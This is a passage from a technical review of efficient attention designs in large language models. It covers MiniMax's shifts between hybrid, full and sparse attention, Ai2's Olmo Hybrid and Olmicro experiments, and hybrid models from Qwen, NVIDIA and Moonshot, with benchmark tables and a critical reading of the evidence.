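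Other difficulties had more to do with the architecture. When MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly, the gradients could explode. The company attributed this to the different decay rates of early and late layers, and it lengthened the texts in four stages instead. It had also rebuilt its training and serving software for MiniMax-Text-01, because existing software was optimised for softmax attention. Switching architectures took real work, which MiniMax had already done by the time it designed M2.

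### Why M2 went back to full attention

M2 nevertheless used full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, concluded in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that efficient attention could not yet reliably outperform full attention in a production system.

The first reason was quality. During the development of MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and a long-text test. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, where the model must find one fact to know which fact to look for next. MiniMax built a proxy test for this weakness and changed the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the proxy would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other, unmeasured weaknesses.

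Neither Sun nor the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size. A plausible cause is the small number of attention layers. Each lookup in a chain depends on the result of the previous one, so the lookups have to happen in successive layers, and a model with ten attention layers has fewer chances to do this than one with 80. MiniMax has not published a test of this idea.

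Sun also complained about how much computation it takes to compare models. If two models each get about half the answers right on a test, reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points takes roughly 10,000 independent questions. When each question is an hour of agent work, the test uses a lot of the computation that efficient attention is supposed to save.

Sun saw saving computation as the only reason to use efficient attention. A laboratory with unlimited computing power would gain little from it, and one that wanted better results from the same number of tokens would probably try something else. The hybrid therefore had to be no worse than full attention in quality, including on abilities that are hard to measure, and it had to deliver its theoretical savings in practice. Sun estimated that linear attention would in theory start to save computation at a few thousand tokens, but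 named three problems that kept it from doing so at that length in practice.

Serving software saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. A KV cache tolerates this fairly well because the software writes each entry once, so its rounding error doesn't grow. A recurrent layer keeps adding to the same numbers in its state, so errors can build up. For example, one common 8-bit format can represent only even numbers between 16 and 32, so adding 1 to 16 gives 16 again and the new information is lost.

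**Prefix caching.** Many requests begin with the same text. A coding agent, for example, repeatedly sends the same project files and tool history. With attention, the server can cache the keys and values for that text and reuse them. If a new request shares the first 9,000 tokens of an old one, the server keeps those 9,000 entries and drops the rest. A recurrent state also includes the tokens that came after the shared text, so the server can reuse it only if it saved a copy exactly where the shared text ends.

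Each copy of MiniMax-Text-01's recurrent state takes about 147 MB at two bytes per number, as much as the model's KV cache for 3,584 tokens. Saving a copy every 256 tokens would take more memory than using full attention in every layer. A server can save fewer copies, for instance only at the end of each message, but then it can reuse less of its earlier computation. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, later solved this problem for its own hybrid.

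In speculative decoding, a recurrent model that checks a draft of several tokens has to restore an earlier state when it rejects part of the draft, as RWKV's developers also found. This mattered to MiniMax because it trained M2 with an extra module that can draft tokens, and later increased the number of these modules to three.

Sun thought all three problems looked solvable. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, likewise calls them constraints of current implementations, not inherent limits of efficient attention.

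Full attention also had drawbacks. If M2's attention heads are as wide as those in MiniMax's other models, its KV cache takes about six times as much memory per token as MiniMax-Text-01's. The maximum text length fell from a million tokens to about 197,000.

### What the M2 experiments tested

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares full attention with sliding-window attention rather than with lightning attention. MiniMax took models pretrained with full attention, limited some of the attention to a window, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different ratios of the two kinds of attention and mixed them both between layers and within a layer. The first five rows below come from pretraining, and the last four come from models that MiniMax had also fine-tuned on example answers.

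| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Finding several hidden facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating a rare language with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
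| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench (searching for information) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The damage is clear at 128,000 tokens but does not appear in MMLU or the shorter retrieval test. The agent results are noisier. The gap on GAIA is two of 103 tasks, and the 4.5-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, could easily be chance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says the windowed versions did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, while differences on shorter tasks were small and mixed.

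Sun attributed the failure to making the change after attention heads had already specialized. Early in pretraining, some heads learn to retrieve facts from far back in the text, and others learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A window cuts these heads off from most of the text, and further training can hardly shift their functions to other parts of the model. MiniMax tried to identify these heads and keep full attention for them, but could not find them all.

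Models trained with sliding-window attention from the start may not suffer in the same way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) compared attention designs in a 16.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Full attention averaged 30.8% on four tests at 32,000 tokens and 29.0% at 128,000. The final sliding-window design averaged 30.5% and 29.6%. These results fit Google's findings with Gemma 3.

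MiniMax's figures therefore show that converting a finished model to sliding windows is risky. They provide little evidence about lightning attention, which had beaten sliding windows by 40 points in MiniMax's retrieval test a year earlier. The case against the hybrid that MiniMax shipped depends on Sun's description.

### Scholak's reply

Many readers took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. Within days, Torsten Scholak (2025) replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. Scholak, whose team had a stake in the answer because it was building hybrids, read Sun as saying that the technology was not ready for production at that scale. That is a fair reading, since Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected the benefits to grow as texts got longer.

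Scholak confirmed the practical complaints from experience, since his team had struggled with software that would not compile and serving programs that lacked basic features. He went further than Sun on prefix caching, arguing that the savings over full attention vanish once a server reuses the cached text. This is largely true of processing the prompt but too strong for generating the answer, because the model still has to read the whole KV cache in every full-attention layer for each new token.

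Scholak mainly argued that the right choice depends on how people use the model. A model that answers one hard question can reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and discard most of each chunk before starting the next, which keeps the compute for full attention manageable. M2 can't do this across a long conversation because it works worse if its earlier reasoning is deleted, so the text and the compute needed for attention keep growing. He concluded that hybrids would eventually become essential for this kind of use, which MiniMax had designed M2 for.

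He also proposed using a search to decide where to keep full attention, since MiniMax had struggled to find the heads that need it. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron had searched some 30 billion arrangements of a 36-layer model and kept full attention in only three layers. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model generated text 21 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B at 64,000 tokens and beat it on standard tests. Beating a model less than half its size is a modest achievement, though, and Scholak acknowledged that nobody had shown the method working anywhere near M2's size.

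In his reply, he wrongly describes the failed conversion as one from full attention to lightning attention. Sun and the technical report both describe a conversion to sliding windows. The mistake makes MiniMax's published evidence look more damaging to linear attention than it is.

### M3 and sparse attention

MiniMax gave up full attention again about seven months after M2, when it launched M3 on 1 June 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *minimax m3*). M3 uses a form of sparse attention designed to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). Sun co-wrote that paper.

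The method resembles DeepSeek's, but it selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens. A small indexer scores every earlier token and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group of heads that shares keys and values then uses ordinary softmax attention to read the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, so it reads at most 2,048 tokens.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on a 109-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained one version with full attention and one with sparse attention from almost the start, each on 3 trillion tokens. A third version switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

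| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.7% | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0% | 64.0% | 57.9% |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The first two versions had almost identical loss curves. After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0% for full attention. On RULER's simple multi-hop task, which requires following a chain of variable assignments, it scored 96.8% against 97.8%. It scored two points lower on finding and ranking relevant documents, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as future work.

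This is better evidence than MiniMax had for its first hybrid, because the models were larger, trained on three times as much text and good enough at mathematics for a weakness to show. But the first hybrid had also looked equal in a matched test, and its deficit appeared only at a larger scale. MiniMax says sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities", and it has not released a full-attention version of M3 for comparison.

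Sparse attention saves more computation than the lightning hybrid at the text lengths MiniMax now cares about. In the 109-billion-parameter model, it cuts the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens. Measured speed rose less, by a factor of 14.2 for reading a prompt and 7.6 for generating text, because choosing the blocks takes time and reading scattered blocks is less efficient. The indexer does most of the remaining computation, and its work still grows with the length of the text. By the paper's formula, the saving in this model cannot exceed a factor of about 32, however long the text gets.

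Sparse attention also avoids the infrastructure problems that had counted against lightning attention, because it has no recurrent state to round or restore. According to the vLLM project, its serving program stores M3's keys and values in an ordinary cache, in pages that match the 128-token blocks. vLLM supported prefix caching and speculative decoding for M3 on the day of its release, although vLLM's developers had to adapt the software that reads the blocks. The drawback, as with DeepSeek's first version, is that the KV cache doesn't shrink.

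MiniMax has stayed with this approach. It announced M4 in December 2026, and TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) gives its size as 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active per token. Sparse attention and storage on solid-state drives help keep its running costs down, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

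## Olmo Hybrid: the same model trained with two architectures

MiniMax published no scores for the weakness it found in its hybrid. Outsiders could learn more by comparing a hybrid and a transformer that were both fully public and trained for as long as production models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, came close to providing such a pair in March 2026 with Olmo Hybrid 7B, a version of its open transformer Olmo 3 7B with Gated DeltaNet in most layers.

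NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 were less closely matched. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, note that NVIDIA's transformer and hybrid also differed in normalisation, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions.

### What Ai2 matched and what it changed

Like Gemma 3, Olmo 3 7B already uses sliding windows to make attention more efficient. It has three sliding-window layers, with windows of 4,096 tokens, for each full-attention layer. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. The experiment therefore compares recurrence with sliding-window attention rather than with full attention.

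Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer. A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than the attention layer it replaces, so Merrill and colleagues removed two of the 32 heads. The hybrid still has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3. In early tests, the hybrid trained about 2.5% faster.

The two models were trained on different data. In its March newsletter, Ai2 (2026) mentioned "an improved data mix" but still credited the efficiency gains to the architecture. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) identifies the mix as the one from Olmo 3 32B. Merrill and colleagues also tried the 7B model's mix and saw similar trends, but only early in training.

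The hybrid's learning rate schedule also differed, mainly late in the run. In mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, the hybrid used a lightly filtered version of Olmo 3 7B's data and twice the batch size. Any of these changes could have helped it.

### How much training the hybrid saved

On web text, Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, a savings factor of 1.54 (1/0.65). It reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, a factor of 1.96. Allowing for the hybrid's extra parameters lowers these factors to about 1.5 and 1.9. On six other benchmarks, the hybrid needed between 19% and 58% fewer tokens, so the factor depends heavily on the test.

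The better data probably inflates these figures, but Ai2's way of measuring them deflates them. The hybrid's learning rate fell gradually until the end of the run and was still about a third of its peak when the hybrid caught up on web text. Loss usually drops further as the rate falls, so a run planned to be shorter, with the rate falling sooner, would probably have caught up with even fewer tokens.

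The table gives scores after pretraining and for the finished base models, which had also gone through mid-training and training on long texts.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, finished | Hybrid, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
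| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

Ai2 had not used the last three tests while developing Olmo 3. The finished hybrid lost on two of them by less than a point each. Its largest leads were on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge.

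It also did better on long texts. These are the scores on RULER, the test of retrieval and related skills:

| Model and position method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 6 points when both use YaRN, which stretches a model's position encoding to cover longer texts. Ai2's headline lead of 14.1 points comes from comparing Olmo 3 using YaRN to the hybrid using DroPE, which removes the encoding altogether. Merrill and colleagues think DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers process tokens in order and so carry information about position. They give no DroPE result for Olmo 3, which might also have gained from it.

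### The scaling study

Merrill and colleagues trained three kinds of small model on identical data: a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. One run could provide all five measurements because they lowered the learning rate to zero at each point and then raised it again.

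They then fitted the usual curve, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, to the 35 results for each design. With all five coefficients free, the uncertainty was too large to tell the designs apart. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B, the coefficient for loss due to limited data, was clearly lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) compared with 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0).

But the lower B doesn't guarantee an advantage for large models, because the same fit gives the hybrid a higher E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data (1.597 against 1.569). At Olmo Hybrid's size and token count, the hybrid's lower A and B together reduce the loss by about 0.029, and its higher E adds back 0.028. The two intervals for E overlap, so the difference in E may be noise. Olmo Hybrid itself did have a lower loss than Olmo 3, at 2.14 against 2.17 averaged over 11 text collections.

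The fit with free exponents predicted losses of 2.14 and 2.16. The real gap was slightly larger, which could reflect the hybrid's better data. But the same method's prediction for Olmo 3 32B was off by 0.03, so the method is too imprecise to show whether the data made a difference.

The free fit produces the widely quoted projection that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. Both figures are for reaching a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small runs, which a large model reaches very early in training. A 70-billion-parameter transformer would need 9.0 billion tokens to reach it and a hybrid 4.8 billion, whereas laboratories train models of that size on trillions. The 95% interval for the factor at 70 billion parameters runs from 0.71 to 5.81. Of the six model sizes in the projection, only 3 billion has an interval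 that excludes 1, the value at which both architectures need the same number of tokens.

A second projection fixes the training compute and chooses the best model size for it. At 10²² operations, it predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, which corresponds to a savings factor of about 1.75. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's, so it includes zero. Training Olmo Hybrid itself took about 26 times that much compute. At 10²⁰ operations and below, where the small runs provide direct evidence, the intervals exclude zero. The hybrid's advantage is therefore well established for small models, but the evidence at larger sizes comes mostly from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained on somewhat different data.

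The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the exact share of attention. The table gives prediction error at 1 billion parameters, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Design | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 3 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 7 | 0.675 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | no attention | 0.677 |
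| Transformer | no recurrence | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 3 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | no attention | 0.718 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid lost to the transformer at this size, although it had won at most smaller sizes. In NVIDIA's comparison at 8 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer, so the ranking may depend on other design and training choices. The models in the table also differ slightly in parameter count, and gaps of a few thousandths mean little.

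### What a hybrid can compute in theory

Merrill and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gains, which starts from state tracking. A model needs state tracking for following the variables in a running program and for the cup problem, which RWKV-7 can solve in theory and transformers probably can't.

Ai2's version of Gated DeltaNet can subtract up to twice what it reads under a key, which makes the necessary swaps possible. The versions in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear lack this extension.

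A hybrid can also do what Merrill and colleagues call state-based recall, a task that combines state tracking with recall. Suppose a program stores the list 0, 1, 1, 0, sets a to 2 and b to 4, and then swaps a and b. The model must then give the item at position a, which is now the fourth item, 0.

With a long list and many swaps among five variables, attention alone would fail to track the swaps, and a recurrent state alone would be too small to hold the list. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can work out the final value of a, and an attention layer can then fetch the item at that position. Alternatively, attention can first fetch the five items that the variables point to, and the recurrent layers can then apply the swaps to them.

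Merrill and colleagues prove that one change of layer type is enough for this task. They also prove that a hybrid given extra blank tokens to compute with can solve every problem in the class NC¹, which includes evaluating nested true-or-false formulas.

The Olmo Hybrid paper tested the idea on four-layer models. The table gives accuracy on the hardest version of each task, with 128 swaps, 128 list items or both. Random guessing would score 20% on state tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

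| Task | Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid without double subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Recall | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

These results are the best of several runs for each design, so they show what a model can learn rather than what it usually learns. The transformer also got only 51% on state tracking with four updates. The theory doesn't rule out success on such short sequences, so the failure probably comes more from training than from limits on what the transformer can compute.

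To explain why tracking swaps would help a model answer exam questions, Merrill and colleagues start from an existing theory in which language modelling consists of a huge number of separate skills, some common and some rare. A model picks up each skill after seeing enough examples. If the architecture can't express a skill compactly, the model has to memorise many cases and needs more examples. A more expressive architecture therefore learns more from the same data, which lowers B.

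The effect could be large enough to explain the results. Suppose the hybrid can express every skill, and the transformer needs a hundred times as many examples to learn 7.6% of them. With an exponent of 0.22, the transformer's B would be about 13% higher, which matches the fixed-exponent fit. But nobody has measured what share of skills in ordinary text a transformer can't express.

One of Ai2's experiments counts against this explanation. The 1-billion-parameter hybrid scored slightly better without the double subtraction (0.667 bits per byte) than with it (0.669), even though the small models needed this feature for state tracking. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They also found that sudden jumps in the gradient became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in the hybrid, so smoother training may account for some of the gain. The programming scores don't clearly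 support the explanation either, since tracking variables should help with code, yet the hybrid was behind in programming after pretraining.

### Gains in knowledge and losses in reasoning

Ai2 then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training recipe, which turns a base model into an assistant. It trained the model first on long reasoning examples, then on ordinary answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. The data was almost the same for both models.

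| Test | Olmo 3, reasoning stage | Hybrid, reasoning stage | Olmo 3, final stage | Hybrid, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| PopQA (facts) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 65.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell behind in competition mathematics. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the gaps are about one problem after the reasoning stage and three or four after the final stage. The early gaps are small, but the result deserves attention because MiniMax had also reported that its hybrid was weaker at complex reasoning.

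Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, discusses possible causes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Much of the training data consists of answers written by stronger "teacher" models, and his best guess is that the hybrid differs enough from a transformer to need different teachers. Ai2 had developed its data on ordinary transformers, which would have favoured Olmo 3. This explanation is plausible, but Ai2 has not reported an experiment that separates a poor fit with the data from a weakness of the architecture. Merrill and colleagues also say they have not tested whether the hybrid behaves differently in safety evaluations.

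### Serving software and the cost of reinforcement learning

Some of the hybrid's problems came from software. Its scores in vLLM dropped sharply unless Ai2 turned off two optimisations. One of them was compilation, which speeds up the model's code but slightly changes how numbers are rounded. Merrill and colleagues suspect that these small errors build up in the recurrent state, as Sun had warned at MiniMax. Storing the state as 32-bit numbers restored similar scores with compilation left on, which supports their explanation.

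Turning compilation off made the hybrid slow. The slowdown matters most in reinforcement learning, where generating answers takes most of the time. In Ai2's first measurements with answers of 32,000 tokens, the uncompiled hybrid generated 654 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Lambert concluded that reinforcement learning took more compute on the hybrid than on Olmo 3, although saving memory on long answers should have been one of the hybrid's main advantages. He expected the open-source tools to need another three to six months.

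Merrill and colleagues report that changes to their vLLM code soon recovered much of the lost speed. Their table of generation speeds, in tokens per second per machine, probably includes these changes, because its uncompiled figures are higher than the first ones.

| Answer length | Olmo 3 | Hybrid, compiled | Hybrid, uncompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 2,164 | 3,077 | 1,565 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1,510 | 2,736 | 1,592 |
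| 16,000 tokens | 1,690 | 1,876 | 1,495 |
| 32,000 tokens | 1,247 | 1,422 | 1,066 |

With compilation, the hybrid is faster at every length. Without it, the hybrid is still 15% slower than Olmo 3 at 32,000 tokens.

Merrill and colleagues also project that a full reinforcement learning run with 32,000-token answers would take 58,900 GPU-hours on the uncompiled hybrid and 73,800 on Olmo 3. That comparison is probably too favourable to the hybrid. The projected generation times are for 128 GPUs with both models, but to get GPU-hours they multiply those times by the smallest number of GPUs that could hold the work, 64 for the hybrid and 96 for Olmo 3. This is only right if packing more answers onto each GPU doesn't slow generation.

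### Which words the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill used the two 7-billion-parameter models to find out where the hybrid's lower loss comes from. They gave both models the same books, articles, code and web pages and compared the probability each assigned to every next token.

The hybrid's advantage was largest on words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Its loss on these was 0.038 lower than Olmo 3's, so it typically gave the right word about 4% more probability. On grammatical words such as "the" and "of", the difference was 0.024. The advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and it nearly vanished when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. Attention can find the earlier phrase directly, so a recurrent layer has little to add.

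Li and Merrill also wrote short artificial texts with a gap of up to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word that depends on it. The hybrid was better at choosing the right pronoun for a person introduced earlier and at identifying which of two things had a certain property. The transformer was better at closing brackets and tags at every distance. Olmo 3's sliding windows don't explain the hybrid's advantages, because they are four times as long as the largest gap. Li and Merrill hypothesize that the recurrent layers track the people and things in a text as it develops.

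The difference in training data makes the results from ordinary text harder to interpret, because better data could also improve predictions of meaningful words, which depend more on knowledge than grammatical words do. However, Li and Merrill found a similar pattern in three 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. On meaningful words that did not complete a repeated phrase, the hybrid was best, followed by the pure recurrent model and then the transformer.

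The pure recurrent model and the transformer had about the same loss over all tokens late in training. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, the recurrent model's loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) concludes that overall loss is too coarse a measure for comparing these architectures. Measuring loss separately on repeated phrases takes almost no extra computation, so a lab could detect a recall problem early in training.

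### Olmicro

Ai2 continued with hybrids and on 30 November 2026 released Olmicro, five open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They have four Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer and use no position encoding. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), the largest needs 1.55 GiB of memory for a 64,000-token text, while a model of the same size with attention in every layer needs 7.50 GiB. Newer hybrids such as Qwen3.5 score higher on long texts.

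Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reports that the 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's base-model tests after training on 5.27 trillion tokens, while SmolLM3 3B averaged 56.7 after 11.2 trillion. This comparison is weak evidence about architecture, because the two models come from different developers and were trained on different data, and Olmicro has no matching transformer.

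Olmicro shows that reinforcement learning on a small hybrid is practical. Applying 400 steps directly to the largest base model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%. This training took less than seven hours on a single multi-GPU machine for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Running the models in vLLM still required a plugin.

*Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) compares the Olmicro suite with Pythia, whose training checkpoints researchers have used to study how transformers memorise text and acquire abilities. Ai2 released 1,707 checkpoints for Olmicro, along with the training data and code, so researchers can now study the same questions in a hybrid model.

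## Qwen, NVIDIA and Kimi: hybrids in large open-weight models

Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro are research models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Companies had already put larger hybrids into products. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024, less than four months after the Mamba paper. Jamba had seven Mamba layers for each attention layer (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*).

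Most hybrids released in the year after Jamba were small, and MiniMax gave up its large one in October 2025. But around that time Alibaba, NVIDIA and Moonshot AI (the Beijing company that makes Kimi) were adopting hybrids. Each tried one in a separate or smaller model and then used the design in its main product line.

### From trial models to main product lines

Alibaba released its trial model, Qwen3-Next, in September 2025. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Its 48 layers form 12 identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Raschka notes that Qwen3.5 brought this pattern into Alibaba's main model family. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has 15 of these groups. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) lists every generation from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 as a hybrid.

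NVIDIA used a different recurrent layer, Mamba-2. After an 8-billion-parameter experiment in 2024, it built Nemotron-H in 2025, with up to 56 billion parameters. Nemotron 3 followed, in Nano, Super and Ultra sizes.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | Mamba | 7 for each attention layer | |
| Ling 2.5 | Lightning attention | 7 for each attention layer | |
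| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80B | Gated DeltaNet | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8T | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 | 24 |

These developers used four kinds of recurrent layer besides the original Mamba, with three to seven recurrent layers for each attention layer. The finished models also differ in many other ways, so controlled experiments are more useful for judging these choices.

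### How much attention to keep

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. They tested six kinds of recurrent layer, both alone and with one attention layer for every 3, 6, 12 or 24 recurrent ones.

Scores on general language tests barely changed with the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, but recall improved significantly with more attention layers. A laboratory that chose its ratio by loss alone could use too few attention layers without noticing. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer. That range includes the Qwen and Nemotron models in the table but not Jamba or Ling 2.5.

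They also found that the recurrent layer that performed best on its own was not always the best in a hybrid. They recommend Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2. HGRN-2 is a linear-attention layer that writes most strongly to the parts of its state that it fades fastest. The evidence for a ranking is thin, though. At 340 million parameters, the best version of each design averaged between 43.6% and 45.6% on six tests, and the transformer averaged 44.4%.

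Moonshot ran its own test of the ratio before building Kimi Linear, the trial model described in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The test models had 16 layers each and equal training compute. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with attention in all 16 layers, 5.66 with attention in eight, 5.65 in four, 5.70 in two and 5.82 in one, so the model with one attention layer was worse than the transformer. Quality was practically equal with attention in half or a quarter of the layers, and Moonshot chose a quarter because it costs less to serve.

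### Kimi Delta Attention

The recurrent layer in Kimi Linear is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. Both layers decay the state, correct what it returns for the current key and write the new value. The difference is in the decay. For each token, Gated DeltaNet computes one rate for a whole head, while KDA computes 128 rates, one for each dimension, or channel, of the key:

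Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

Suppose a head with only two key dimensions has the state (5, 2), and the 2 is no longer useful. To halve the 2, Gated DeltaNet must also halve the 5, which gives (2.5, 1). KDA can multiply the 5 by 0.999 and the 2 by 0.5, which gives (4.995, 1). A KDA head can therefore keep a name through a long document while it forgets the details of each paragraph.

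RWKV-6 already had a separate decay for each key dimension, and RWKV-7 combined this with a correction. KDA is a more restricted version of the RWKV-7 update that uses the same key to remove the old value and write the new one, which saves several matrix multiplications. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that KDA's software runs about twice as fast as software for the general form.

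Zhang and colleagues first compared KDA, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 in two-layer models on three artificial tasks: reversing a string, recalling the values stored under several keys, and tracking 64 stacks. KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length up to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two tasks in about a third as many training steps. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. Dao and Gu had seen it do well on a similar recall test, so results on such small tasks evidently depend a lot on the model's settings.

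A second developer has since found an advantage for KDA in larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by about 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The finished 80-billion-parameter model uses three KDA layers for each attention layer.

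### The matched comparison at 48 billion parameters

Moonshot then trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One used latent attention, a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek introduced, in every layer. The other two were hybrids that used latent attention in the same share of their layers. One used Gated DeltaNet in the remaining layers, and the other used KDA. The scores below are from *Kimi Linear*. The last five rows cover texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

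| Test | Full attention | KDA hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
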